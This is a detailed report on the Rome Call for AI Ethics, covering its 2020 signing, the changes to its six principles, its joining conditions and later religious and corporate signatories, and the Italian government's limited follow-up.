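# The Rome Call for AI Ethics and Italy's Role in It

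## What was signed in February 2020 and what the text asks for

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a voluntary statement of principles on how people should build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Its first signatories, in Rome on 28 February 2020, were the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body for bioethics; the technology companies Microsoft and IBM; the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO); and Italy's minister for technological innovation. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) is only a few pages long and ends with six numbered principles, each a single sentence. Summaries tend to give only these principles, but the chapters before them contain some of the more definite requests, including one for new regulation.

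### The Academy and the signing

The Academy was not an obvious host for technology executives, because its traditional subjects were birth, death and medicine, such as abortion, prenatal diagnosis, euthanasia and stem cells. Pope Francis (2019) marked the 25th anniversary of its founding in *Robo Ethics, address of Pope Francis*. Three days before the signing, its president, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, explained in the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020) that Francis had asked the Academy to reflect on new technologies, and that it had taken up human life in the technological era in 2017 and robotics in 2019. He added that "those directly concerned", presumably the industry, had invited the Academy in. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and member of the Academy, told Tews (2025), in *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of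 Artificial Intelligence*, that large American technology companies and the Vatican first made contact in 2016 and 2017.

The Academy's 2020 assembly ran from 26 to 28 February. Gomes (2020), in *Pope*, gives the title of its workshop as "The 'Good' Algorithm? Artificial Intelligence: Ethics, Law, Health". The workshop drew 356 participants from 41 countries, according to the National Catholic Register's *Pontifical Academy for Life, IBM, Microsoft, Call for Ethical Use of AI* (2020). On the last morning, the Academy held a public event in an auditorium near Saint Peter's Basilica, where five people signed the Rome Call: Paglia for the Academy, Microsoft's president Brad Smith, IBM's executive vice-president John Kelly III, FAO's director-general Qu Dongyu, and the Italian minister Paola Pisano. Francis cancelled his planned address because of what the Vatican called a "slight indisposition",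 and Paglia read it for him.

David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, spoke at the event but did not sign, though some press reports say otherwise. The Italian news outlet Quotidiano di Ragusa counted him among the signatories, and Kahn (2020), in *In A.I., what would Jesus do?*, wrote that "top officials from the European Union" had signed. The official list, Rome Call for AI Ethics' *The First Signatories*, has five names and mentions Sassoli only as a speaker. The mistake is easy to make because Paglia (2020), in *2020 General Assembly of The Pontifical Academy for Life*, named the European Parliament alongside FAO when he thanked the participating institutions.

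McCormick reported in the Wall Street Journal (*Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics*, 2020) that IBM and Microsoft hosted representatives of the Academy and gave feedback during the drafting. Cory Labrecque, an Academy member who sat in the audience, adds in AI and Faith's *The Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) that the drafters later submitted the text to the Holy See's Secretary of State for approval. Even so, the text is not Church teaching, and Paglia told reporters that it was "not an official text of the Academy" either. He called it a document of shared commitments that the Academy had proposed. Benanti told Tews that the organisers chose "Rome Call" over "Vatican Call" because they wanted something non-denominational that almost anyone could accept.

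### Algorethics

The text calls what it promotes "algor-ethics", now usually written algorethics. Benanti (2018), who was an engineer before he joined his order, used the term in *Algor-Ethics*, a TEDxRoma talk in May 2018 in which he called for a universal language that would make moral values understandable to a machine. ThinkND's *Soc(AI)ety Seminars, Part 4* also traces the term to 2018. The Pope took it up on 14 November 2019 at a conference on protecting children online. After discussing algorithms that find and remove illegal images, Francis (2019), in *Udienza ai partecipanti al Convegno “Promoting Digital Child Dignity”*, asked computer engineers to commit themselves to a new field of ethics, "algor-etica".

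People have used "algorethics" in different senses. Benanti's is fairly technical. A machine chooses on the basis of numbers, so its choices can reflect human values only if somebody expresses those values as numbers. At the press conference he called for "a way to make good and bad evaluations computable". *Address Prepared by Pope Francis* (Francis, 2020), which Paglia read at the assembly, described something closer to an institution, "a competent and shared review" of the ways technology enters human relationships. Francis thought it was not enough to trust developers' moral sense, and wanted "intermediate social bodies" to speak for users and educators.

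The Rome Call defines algorethics as "the ethical use of AI" according to its six principles, pursued from the start of each algorithm's development ("ethics by design"). Paglia argued that turning to ethical principles is almost useless once a product is "built and in the box", so ethics should guide even the choice of which projects to fund. The text does not oblige signatories to write morality into code or set up a reviewing body, so a company could sign it while doubting that ethics is computable at all.

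### Ethics, education and rights

The Rome Call has an introduction and three chapters before its principles. The chapter on ethics starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and takes from it a list of grounds on which algorithms must not discriminate, among them race, sex, religion, political opinion, social origin and property. It says technical progress must include everyone, aim at the good of humankind and of each person, and care for the planet. It also mentions sustainable food systems, which suits FAO's presence. The chapter rules out any use of AI to exploit people, especially the most vulnerable, and requires that "each person must be aware when he or she is interacting with a machine." The Call does not describe this as a right or include it in the numbered list of principles, though it may be the easiest requirement in the document to check, since it depends on whether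 a company tells its customers that they are talking to a chatbot.

The Rome Call's education chapter is mostly about schools. It describes an overhaul of school curricula as essential and asks for curricula that join the humanities to science and technology. It also asks for equal access to teaching, offline services for older people during the digital transition, and AI tools that help people with disabilities to learn and work. Much of this is work for governments, and it is hard to see what IBM or Microsoft would do differently because of it, beyond paying for training.

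The chapter on rights is the part of the Rome Call that comes closest to law. It says it will be essential to consider "some form of" a "duty of explanation". People should be able to learn an algorithm's decision criteria, purpose and objectives, and each individual should be able to get information on the logic behind a decision. The Rome Call also asks for "new forms of regulation" to make AI more transparent and hold it to ethical principles, especially where a technology poses a higher risk to human rights, as facial recognition does. It proposes no ban, moratorium or model law. Still, two large AI vendors signed a request for more regulation of their own field, which is more than the six principles alone would suggest.

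### Six principles in two wordings

The wording of the principles has changed since 2020. The table shows the original text, with its longer sentences trimmed, beside the shorter version now on the Call's website (Rome Call for AI Ethics, *The call*).

| Principle | 2020 text | Current website |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | "in principle, AI systems must be explainable" | AI systems must be "understandable to all" |
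| Inclusion | Developers must consider "the needs of all human beings", so that everyone can benefit and have "the best possible conditions to express themselves and develop" | Systems "must not discriminate against anyone because every human being has equal dignity" |
| Responsibility (now "Accountability") | Those who design and deploy AI "must proceed with responsibility and transparency" | "there must always be someone who takes responsibility for what a machine does" |
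| Impartiality | "do not create or act according to bias", so as to safeguard "fairness and human dignity" | Systems "must not follow or create biases" |
| Reliability | Systems "must be able to work reliably" | "AI must be reliable" |
| Security and privacy | Systems "must work securely and respect the privacy of users" | Systems "must be secure and respect the privacy of users" |

The transparency principle has become much more demanding. It originally required systems to be explainable in principle, a standard a system meets if some specialist could account for its output. It now requires them to be understandable to all, without the "in principle" qualifier, so a system has to make sense to the person it affects. The inclusion principle has become less demanding, changing from a promise that everyone should benefit to a ban on discrimination, which nearly duplicates the impartiality principle.

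The "Responsibility" principle changed in two steps. A sentence about someone taking responsibility for a machine was added first, and the word "accountability" replaced the heading later. A brochure edition of the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020), which prints the long and short wordings together, already has the new sentence under the old heading. The brochure's web address, as given in Calvin University's *About Rome Call for AI Ethics*, suggests that it dates from March 2022. The new sentence is the bigger change because it requires somebody to answer for the result, whereas the 2020 principle described how designers and deployers should behave while they work.

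The website also describes the signatories' promise more strongly than the 2020 text does. It says they "commit to follow and comply with" the principles, whereas in the 2020 text they "express their desire to work together" to promote algorethics.

### A refused loan

Benanti has used bank lending to explain why AI needs ethics. At the press conference, he said that software can predict who will repay a loan much more accurately than a bank manager can, but that people understand the most efficient algorithms least. The Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *Father Paolo Benanti Explores Rome Call for AI Ethics* reports a podcast in which he argued that a machine with the power to deny someone a loan has to take account of human values as well as execute code. A loan decision is a good test of the six principles. Suppose a woman asks her bank for €10,000 to start a business. The bank uses a model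 bought from a software firm and trained on past customers' repayments. Her score falls just below the cut-off, and the system sends a refusal that no employee has looked at.

Under the transparency principle, the bank must be able to explain the refusal. By the 2020 wording, it might be enough that the software firm's engineers could trace how the score came about, even if nobody tells the applicant. By the website's wording, the applicant herself must be able to understand it, but what she must understand is left open. The bank could name the main factors, such as an irregular income, tell her what change would have led to a different decision, or describe the logic of the whole model. The "duty of explanation" would favour describing the logic, along with the model's purpose, which might be to maximise the bank's profit rather than only to avoid defaults. Neither wording settles whether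 the bank must give up an accurate model for one that it can explain. Stuart Madnick, a professor at MIT, told McCormick that hardly anyone will object to transparency as an idea, but "your notion of transparency and my notion of transparency might be very different".

Inclusion requires the bank to consider people the model serves badly, such as those who have never borrowed. If everyone is to benefit, refusing an applicant could be a failure even when the refusal is statistically sound. The bank might owe her a smaller loan or advice, though it might also owe her nothing. The website's wording makes the refusal easier to defend, because the bank only has to show that it did not discriminate.

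On responsibility, the 2020 text asks both the software firm and the bank to take care. The newer sentence requires someone to answer for the refusal, but does not specify whether that is the firm that built the model, the bank that bought it or the manager who chose the cut-off. It is also unclear what answering involves, which could mean a name at the bottom of the letter, a new review by a person, or compensation.

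Impartiality is the hardest of the six principles to apply. The ethics chapter lists "property" among the forbidden grounds of discrimination, but lenders routinely look at what applicants own. The clause is presumably meant to bar prejudice against the poor and not credit assessment as such, but a bank needs to know how to tell them apart. Impartiality is also hard to define statistically. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two neighbourhoods, and 80 from the richer one and 60 from the poorer one would repay. A model that predicts repayment perfectly approves 80 and 60, which favours the richer neighbourhood. If the bank insists on approving 70 from each, then even with perfect predictions it turns away 10 people who would have repaid and lends to 10 who will not. Each policy has some claim to be unbiased, but the bank cannot follow both.

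Reliability could mean that the same application always gets the same answer, or that the predictions hold up in a recession unlike anything in the training data. The text sets no maximum error rate. The security and privacy principle requires the bank to guard the applicant's records, but does not specify whether the bank may use her card purchases in the model. It can also conflict with impartiality, because a bank may have to find out its customers' religion to check whether its model disfavours a religious minority.

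The requirement about machines, which is not on the list, is simpler. If it covers a letter that software sent, the bank can meet it with one line telling her that software sent it.

### How the text compares with others

AI and Faith's *AI and Ethics* found much the same looseness by comparing documents. AI and Faith is an organisation that works on AI ethics with religious traditions in view. Its research director collected published ethics statements from companies, governments and non-profits, sorted their principles into more than 40 categories, and compared the Rome Call's six principles with statements from over 30 other organisations. They conflicted with none of the other statements, but the Call was among the shorter and least explanatory documents.

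Most of the complaints are about undefined terms. "Explainable" is not defined. "Transparency" applies to systems in one principle and to developers in another. The reliability principle is circular because it defines reliability as working reliably. "Security" could mean physical safety, or even job security. The analysis also found no accountability clause, no principle against harming people and no religious source, and concluded that the principles offer developers no guidance they could act on.

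The full text addresses some of these criticisms. Education and human rights are listed as missing topics, but both are discussed at length before the principles. The rights chapter gives "explainable" some content through the duty of explanation, and its reference to "digital security measures" makes job security an unlikely reading of "security". The count of missing categories is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a short document will lack most of the topics pooled from dozens of others. AI and Faith acknowledges the earlier chapters but objects, with good reason, that none of the principles includes their contents. Algorethics, which the signatories say they want to promote, is defined by the six principles alone, so the duty of explanation and the request for regulation fall outside the definition.

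The criticism about accountability still holds after the change of heading. The analysis criticizes the Call for setting no consequence for a signatory that breaks the principles, and a rule that someone must answer for a machine does not add one. It contrasts the Call with the European Commission's expert guidelines of the time, which cover audits and redress for people harmed.

The finding about religious sources is correct, but Benanti's account of the name suggests that the omission was deliberate. The text cites the Universal Declaration and no scripture, which probably made it easier for a UN agency and two companies to sign. It is harder to explain why the drafters included no rule against harm, only a narrower one against exploitation. A review for the Council of Europe (2020) found that voluntary AI principles were converging on transparency, justice, non-maleficence (doing no harm),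 responsibility and privacy. Only non-maleficence has no clear counterpart among the Call's six principles. The review also urged policymakers to resolve the ambiguities in such principles, so the vagueness is not unique to the Rome Call.

The drafters called their work only "a step forward" in the search for a common language, a phrase AI and Faith quotes approvingly, and Paglia described the first signing as "not a culmination, but a starting point" in the official press release, Rome Call for AI Ethics' *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022). Loose wording is reasonable in a first step if it gets such different parties to sign. It suits the website's promise to "follow and comply" less well, because the bank in the example could claim compliance whether it granted or refused the loan. Labrecque, writing soon after the event, thought the remaining work was to spell out the principles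 and settle how they could influence policy and industry when they hinder innovation and productivity.

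## How organisations join and who has signed since 2020

The RenAIssance Foundation took on the job of extending the Rome Call beyond its first five signatories. Pope Francis established the foundation on Archbishop Paglia's proposal on 12 April 2021, a little over a year after the first signing.

### The RenAIssance Foundation

The RenAIssance Foundation is a non-profit organisation with "public canonical juridical personality", which makes it a legal person under Church law. It is based at the Academy and describes itself as the Academy's "instrumental entity". It aims to promote ethical reflection on AI, to work with states, universities and companies to spread the Rome Call, and to raise money for both. Its website gives bank details for donations.

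The same people run the Academy and the Foundation. Paglia was president of both until 2025. By October of that year Monsignor Renzo Pegoraro had taken over both posts, according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025). Andrea Ciucci, a priest, is secretary general of both, and Benanti is the Foundation's scientific director. The Foundation is therefore not an outside supervisor, since its president also heads one of the signatories.

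The RenAIssance Foundation's work is mostly events and persuasion, judging by its *Mission Report* for October 2022 to October 2023. The year's activities included a university summit in Indiana, an interfaith signing at the Vatican, and three videos that Microsoft's Brad Smith posted on his own social media accounts. The Foundation also lists Benanti's appointment to the UN's advisory body on AI among the year's main events. Its small research arm, the Study Centre, produced its first paper in April 2023, by Simona Bonini Baldini, on the use of AI in managing migration, but the paper was still "soon to be published" at the end of the reporting period.

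The Foundation's strategy is to promote signing "as a lever for the adoption of algorethics by design". Companies are supposed to sign first and then change how they design their systems. The report has no information about those changes. It also has no figures for donations or spending, so a reader cannot tell whether signatory companies help fund the Foundation.

### The conditions for joining

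An organisation that wants to sign can start at the RenAIssance Foundation's *Join Us* page. The Foundation is looking for candidates with the size, credibility and impact to speed up AI ethics in "strategic sectors" such as health, education and food safety. Candidates should be able to lead international debate on the principles, and should already have shown through their actions that they want to invest in AI ethics. They must not have adopted policies or taken actions "incompatible with the Call's principles".

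That last criterion is the one most likely to keep out a large and willing company, and it is hard to apply. For example, selling facial recognition software to police forces is probably compatible with the Rome Call, which does not ask for a ban on the technology. If the software misidentifies people with darker skin more often, it conflicts with the impartiality principle. But most large AI vendors have probably released something with a measurable bias, so a strict reading would exclude most of them. The Foundation sets no threshold. The criterion also concerns what a candidate did before it joined.

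Signatories have four duties: to make "concrete commitments" to apply the principles, to promote them in their own field and involve partners who might also sign, to report on their initiatives, and to publicise the Call. Recruitment and publicity do more to spread the Call than to change anyone's conduct. The duty to make concrete commitments could change conduct, but it has no minimum, so a company could meet it by auditing every product or by holding one staff seminar.

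The reporting duty is just as open-ended, since the Foundation does not specify who should receive the reports, how often they are due or whether the public may read them. It also asks for reports on initiatives, not failures. A bank could therefore report that it had trained 500 employees in AI ethics without having to mention the loan applicants its model had wrongly turned away.

In return, the organisation may officially join the Call. It also enters a network of others committed to ethical AI, and its name appears on the Call's website. The conditions include no mention of a fee or certificate.

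The Foundation has published no procedure for vetting candidates, reviewing signatories or removing them, at least not where a candidate would look for one. Neither its joining page nor its description of itself names who decides on applications, sets a date for reviewing signatories, or gives outsiders a way to complain about one. The Foundation may check candidates privately, and an archbishop presumably asks some questions before inviting a chief executive to a ceremony, but outsiders cannot know what the company had to show.

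In his statement in the RenAIssance Foundation's *Speeches*, Paglia said that the Call involves its signatories in "costs and industrial commitment" as they develop and distribute their products. That may be true of a company that takes the principles seriously, but the conditions for joining do not require any particular expense.

Individuals can add their names as endorsers. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Endorsers* table lists each person's nationality, affiliation and role. The endorsers include a bioethics professor in Mexico, an Italian physician, the global head of the Infosys Knowledge Institute, and a member of the editorial board of AI and Faith, the organisation whose analysis found the principles too vague to guide developers. The four duties apply only to organisations, and an endorser does not bind an employer, so the manager's endorsement does not make Infosys, a large IT company,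 a signatory. The terms are easily confused because the Foundation itself often writes of organisations "endorsing" the Call. Vatican News (2024) likewise reported that the Archbishop of Canterbury "endorses" it, though he had signed it at a ceremony in Rome.

### Universities and companies

Universities were among the first to follow the original five signatories. Sapienza University of Rome's *Sapienza joins Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) announced that its rector would formally join on 30 October 2020, eight months after the first signing. Eight more universities signed in October 2022 at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, during a summit organised by the Academy, IBM and Notre Dame. The eight were Notre Dame, the University of Florida, the University of Navarra, the University of Johannesburg, Chuo University in Tokyo, SWPS University in Warsaw, Schiller International University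 in Madrid and the Catholic University of Croatia. IBM's director of research, Dario Gil, spoke at the ceremony, according to the Notre Dame Tech Ethics Lab's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics*. IBM was thus helping to bring in others, as expected under the joining conditions. The summit drew 28 universities, so about 20 did not sign there.

In September 2023 the heads of some Latin American universities signed after meeting Francis. The mission report does not give their number or make clear whether they signed for their universities or for themselves.

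Other technology companies took longer to join. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was the first large one announced after Microsoft and IBM. Its chief executive, Chuck Robbins, signed on 24 April 2024 after an audience with the Pope. Cristiano Amon signed for the chipmaker Qualcomm on 13 June 2025, according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Qualcomm Signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025). Sabastian Niles, president and chief legal officer of the business software company Salesforce, followed on 27 October 2025.

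These companies presented signing as confirming what they already believed. In the Holy See Press Office's *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024), Robbins said that the principles "align with Cisco's core belief" about trust. Niles said that Salesforce was "deepening" an existing commitment and mentioned its Agentforce product as an example of trusted innovation. Neither announcement contains a specific new commitment, such as a planned product change or a deadline, although concrete commitments are the first thing the Foundation requires. The companies may have made such commitments privately, but publishing them would have been the easiest way to show that signing meant something.

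The RenAIssance Foundation's news list, as of 5 December 2026, has no signing by OpenAI, Google, Meta or Anthropic, the developers of the best-known AI models, and none by any government after Italy's. The Salesforce announcement names Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as the global technology leaders that had already signed. The Foundation has issued a press release for each of its recent large technology signatories, so it is unlikely that any of the four model developers joined unnoticed. Their absence matters because the Rome Call relies on ethics by design, and a company that builds its products on another company's model makes only some of the design decisions. Salesforce can choose what its AI agents may do with a customer's records, but if it buys in the underlying model, it has no say over the data used to train it.

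The newest signatories are mostly smaller organisations. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the RenAIssance Foundation posted entries for GEDAI, the Ursuline Academy of Dallas, the Arrupe Virtual Learning Institute, the Imam Mahdi Association of Marjaeya and the Roya Institute for Global Justice. The Roya Institute linked its decision to its work on human rights and discrimination. The Foundation seeks candidates that can give a "decisive acceleration" to AI ethics. A school in Dallas can teach the principles but seems unlikely to have that effect. The Foundation seems to treat its criteria as describing an ideal candidate and to turn few organisations away for being small.

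### The Abrahamic signing of 2023

Religious leaders signed in two stages, the first at a Vatican ceremony on 10 January 2023. The RenAIssance Foundation organised it with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, an Emirati body that promotes interfaith work, and the interfaith commission of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel. Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate, signed, and Sheikh Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah signed for Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, who heads the Forum and chairs the UAE's Fatwa Council. Paglia signed for the Catholic side, but the Academy had been a signatory since 2020, so the new support was Jewish and Muslim. Francis received the participants and welcomed their wish to involve "the other great world religions".

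Archbishop of Canterbury Justin Welby signed in April 2024, the same month as Cisco. The RenAIssance Foundation titled its announcement "The Anglican Signature of the Rome Call", but the archbishop does not govern the Anglican churches outside England.

### The Hiroshima meeting

The second, larger stage came on 9 and 10 July 2024, when the Academy, the Abu Dhabi Forum, the Chief Rabbinate's commission and Religions for Peace Japan held "AI Ethics for Peace" in Hiroshima, which they chose because an atomic bomb had destroyed it in 1945. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) counts eleven world religions, sixteen new signatories, thirteen nations and more than 150 participants. The religious leaders signed on the second day in the Peace Memorial Park. Representatives of the Japanese government, Microsoft, IBM and Cisco watched, but Japan did not sign.

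The organisers' accounts differ on which religions took part. The Vatican's version of the press release names Buddhism, Hinduism, Zoroastrianism and the Bahá'í faith among the Eastern traditions. The version in Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) omits Zoroastrianism and adds Shinto, Confucianism and Sikhism. Both lists are given as examples. Combined, and with Christianity, Judaism and Islam added, they name ten religions, one short of the total.

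Paglia read aloud a message from Francis, who asked the participants to press for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Francis wrote that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being" (McLellan, 2024, *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development*).

Two further documents came out of the meeting, and reporters have mixed them up. The Religion News Service's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* (2024) says Benanti presented the Hiroshima Appeal, a statement about war and peace. According to the Holy See Press Office (2024), he presented the Hiroshima Addendum, which covers generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video). The organisers presented the Appeal the next day.

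#### The Addendum

The Rome Call predates widespread public use of generative AI. Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum* applies each of the six principles to this technology. In the addendum, transparency means that machine-generated content, however lifelike, "must be immediately recognizable to each user". Accountability requires standards for certifying the source and authenticity of digital content, and a reliable way to trace its origin and history. Inclusion covers the world's cultures, traditions and languages. The addendum adds little to the other three principles: generated content must not amplify existing biases, reliability needs "special attention", and users' security and privacy are "crucial". Separately from the six principles, it includes a request to consider the technology's long-term environmental and social impact.

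The requests about transparency and accountability are more definite than most of the 2020 text. If somebody generates a picture of a flooded hospital and posts it during a storm, the transparency principle requires that people who see it know at once that it is artificial, perhaps from a label in the corner. Because anyone can crop out a label, the accountability principle requires something harder to remove, such as a record attached to the file that shows which program made the picture and who edited it. But a screenshot of the picture carries no such record, and a picture without one may be a fake or just an old photograph. Text is even harder to trace. The transparency principle covers text, but the examples given of content to trace are images, video and audio.

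In the Call, transparency is about whether people can understand a system, and accountability is about who answers for what it does. In the Addendum, both are about telling real content from artificial. A company could therefore label everything its chatbot writes and still be unable to explain why the chatbot told a patient the wrong dose.

It is unclear whom the Addendum binds. According to the press releases, the religious leaders signed the Call and Benanti presented the Addendum, but the releases mention no signatures on the Addendum. The joining conditions refer only to the Call's principles. So does the announcement of Salesforce's signing a year later, although Salesforce sells generative AI. The safest reading is that the Addendum is guidance on the Call.

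#### The Appeal

Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Appeal* is more about weapons than software. It cites 56 ongoing conflicts, which it calls the most since the Second World War, and reports of drones attacking without human judgment. It warns of "a real danger" that the decision to use nuclear weapons will pass to AI. It calls for an immediate end to all armed conflicts, the total abolition of nuclear weapons, and a worldwide commitment to use AI only for the good of humanity and never to harm or destroy life. The appeal is more cautious than Francis on autonomous weapons, asking the countries concerned and the UN to take "the steps necessary" without calling for a ban.

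The Appeal fills two of the gaps that AI and Faith found in the Call, with a rule against harm and an openly religious basis in the Golden Rule of not doing to others what you would not want done to yourself. But the Appeal is a separate document, so a company that signs the Call does not take on the Appeal's rule against harm, and a defence supplier could sign the Call without promising anything about weapons. The Appeal's authorship is also slightly unclear. It is written on behalf of "all of us who came together", which would include the business representatives present, but the press release attributes it to the four organisers, so it would be rash to conclude that Microsoft, IBM or Cisco has called for nuclear abolition.

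### Do the signatures represent most people on Earth?

The organisers argued that the Hiroshima signings made the Rome Call platform "representative of most people on the planet". They said that leaders from every major religion had now signed, and cited a Pew Research Center figure that 85 percent of people worldwide identify with some religion.

Even if the survey figure is right, sixteen new signatories cannot hold a mandate from billions of people, and most of the religions involved have no office that could grant one. Nobody speaks for all Hindus or all Buddhists. AFP's *Eastern religions join call for ethical AI* (2024) describes the signers as "sect leaders", which is more accurate. Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah chairs the fatwa council of one country, and many Jews outside Israel do not accept the authority of its Chief Rabbinate. The Catholic Church comes closest to having an office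 that can speak for all its members, but the Call is not Church teaching.

Identifying with a religion also does not mean agreeing to let its leaders speak for one's views on technology. The organisers count a Buddhist software engineer in Osaka as represented even if she thinks ethics by design is a waste of time or has never heard of the Rome Call.

Clergy from very different traditions read the six principles and were willing to sign them. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, told the Religion News Service that the document does not reflect any single religion's point of view and that its values are common to many. Ciucci, who helped to organise the meeting, said that bringing Jewish and Muslim representatives together had not been easy. If religions sit down to discuss theology, he said, "we will never get out of it alive", but they can work together on something practical.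 Their agreement is valuable, though the loose wording of the text must have made it easier to reach.

### The agreements of 2026

In 2026 the Academy and the Foundation also signed agreements with institutions. The Foundation's partner was the UN's University for Peace (UPEACE). Their three-year memorandum took effect on 1 February, and Ciucci presented it in Rome on 14 March. It covers postgraduate teaching, conferences, exchanges of researchers and students, and joint publications, and leaves the details of each programme to later agreements (RenAIssance Foundation, *Peace and AI*, 2026). Ciucci also announced a master's programme on peace, AI, ethics and interreligious dialogue. A first joint activity followed in April, when the Academy, UPEACE's Rome office and the Pontifical Lateran University invited papers for a project called *AI4Peace 2026* (RenAIssance Foundation, 2026).

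Speakers at the March event presented the Call as a "concrete method of dialogue" as well as a statement of principles. Ciucci argued that universities, religious communities and technology companies need places where they can "truly engage with one another". The light conditions for joining make more sense if the Call is seen as such a place, because a forum for dialogue does not need to expel signatories.

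The Academy itself signed the other agreement, with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, on 16 November 2026. It covers cooperation on the ethics of AI, with interreligious dialogue at its centre. The two organisations had signed a memorandum on ethical issues in research and development in May 2023, according to Lokmat Times' *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, Pontifical Academy for Life sign MoU* (2023). Pegoraro and Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah prepared for the new agreement in June 2026 by discussing research, education and leadership training, according to Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, Vatican’s Pontifical Academy for Life discuss cooperation* (2026).

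## What Italy's government signed and did afterwards

Italy's government took no part in the agreements of 2026, although one of its ministers was among the Rome Call's first five signatories. The Academy and the Foundation belong to the Holy See, which governs the Catholic Church and Vatican City. Vatican City lies inside Rome but has been a separate state since 1929. Italy therefore does not run the initiative, and the Vatican cannot commit Italy to anything.

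### Pisano's signature

Paola Pisano, who signed for Italy, had studied economics in Turin, worked on digital projects for private companies, and served as the city's councillor for innovation. The official list of Giuseppe Conte's second cabinet, Quirinale's *Il Presidente del Consiglio dei Ministri Giuseppe Conte comunica la composizione* (2019), lists her as minister without portfolio for technological innovation and digitalisation. She therefore sat in the cabinet but had no ministry of her own. She worked from within the prime minister's office, mainly on digital identity, electronic payments to public bodies and an app for public services.

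Pisano's signature created no legal duty. A treaty needs parties that intend to bind themselves under international law, and a minister for innovation would normally need special authority to conclude one. The Call's wording is much weaker, and two of its first signatories are companies. Università di Parma's *Elementi di Intelligenza Artificiale*, a project paper for an online course that Pisano's office supported, describes the Call as a "dichiarazione d'intenti" (declaration of intent). If an algorithm wrongly denies an Italian a benefit, she may have other legal remedies, but she cannot sue the state for breaking the Rome Call.

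Pisano may have been a late addition to the event. An advance notice by the Italian news site OFCS listed speeches by the other four signatories and Sassoli, but none by her. Her plan was more definite than the text she signed. According to Quotidiano di Ragusa, she said the aim was to apply principles to companies working with the public administration and to start using AI ethically inside the administration. Filomena Maggino, an adviser to Conte, saw an opportunity to promote suitable legislation in Parliament.

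Pisano's plan could have given the Call some legal force through public contracts. For example, if a city council's tender for software to rank nursery applications required the supplier to explain each ranking to the parents, the winning company would take on that duty by contract, whether or not it had signed the Call.

### What Pisano's office did in 2020

Her interest in AI ethics predated the Call. The *2025 Strategia per l'innovazione tecnologica e la digitalizzazione del Paese*, a plan her office (Ministro per l'Innovazione Tecnologica e la Digitalizzazione) drew up after its first three months, described ethical, responsible and non-discriminatory technology as a pole star of government action. It also proposed an "AI Ethical Lab-el", to be developed with public and private partners.

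As part of that project, Pisano signed a protocol with the Leonardo Foundation, a cultural foundation of the defence company Leonardo, on 17 February 2020, eleven days before she signed the Call. According to PRP Channel, the two sides were to propose a "compliance code" for AI in the public and private sectors, so that systems could be certified as ethically and legally sustainable. This commitment was more demanding than the Call, since a certifier can reject a product. The Call suited a policy she already had, so it is hard to credit the Call with producing that policy.

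Neither commitment seems to have got far while she was in office. Her office's own account of the year, *Sintesi dei risultati più rilevanti di progetti e azioni della Ministra* (Ministro per l'Innovazione Tecnologica e la Digitalizzazione, 2021), has no entry for the label or the compliance code. Its one paragraph on the Call, under international projects, dates the signing to March and summarises the principles, but gives no budget, programme or next step. Other entries include many figures, such as €90 million for innovative services in cities and villages, and €43 million to help municipalities put their services online.

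The same account describes an emergency decree from early in the pandemic that let public bodies buy IT through a negotiated procedure. They had to comply with anti-mafia law and cybersecurity requirements, and to choose from at least four offers, one of them from an innovative start-up or small company. The summary mentions no condition about the ethics of AI. The government had more urgent concerns at the time, but it could have used a rule like this to further Pisano's plan by applying the Call to its suppliers.

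The best match for the Call's education chapter is *Elements of AI*, a free online course. Pisano's office helped release the Italian version in December 2020, aiming to teach the basics to 1 percent of citizens. The University of Helsinki and the company Reaktor created the course, and Finland had offered it to the whole EU during its 2019 presidency, so Italy would probably have adopted it without the Call.

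Pisano left office on 13 February 2021, when Mario Draghi's government replaced Conte's. Vittorio Colao, a former chief executive of Vodafone, took over the post, which was renamed, and held it until October 2022. Giorgia Meloni's government then gave the work to Alessio Butti, an undersecretary, which is a rank below minister. He has held delegated powers over innovation, digital policy and AI since 25 November 2022, according to a decree by the prime minister's office (Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, 2026).

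### Italy's place in the initiative since then

The promoters have described the Italian signatory in several ways. The Rome Call for AI Ethics press release on the first signing named "the Italian Government". For the first anniversary, FAO (2021) quoted Paglia, Microsoft's president, IBM's director of research and FAO's director-general, but no Italian official. It mentioned Italy only where Paglia recalled who had signed. Pisano had left office 13 days earlier, which may fully explain why no Italian official was quoted.

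A year later, Rome Call (2022) credited the "Italian Ministry of Innovation", although Pisano had been a minister without a ministry. Its headline named Microsoft, IBM and FAO but not Italy. The official list of first signatories now calls Pisano the "Former Italian Minister of Innovation", which makes the signature look more like hers than the state's. In the 2025 announcement about Salesforce, the RenAIssance Foundation mentioned companies, FAO, universities and religious representatives, but not Italy. That list only gives examples, so the omission does not show that Italy has withdrawn. Still, the Foundation wants to work with states, and an active founding government would have been an obvious example.

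It is also unclear what the Foundation could ask of Italy. The Foundation was created two months after Pisano left, and it has not said whether its reporting requirement and other conditions apply to earlier signatories. No Italian report, budget or programme under the Call has been found.

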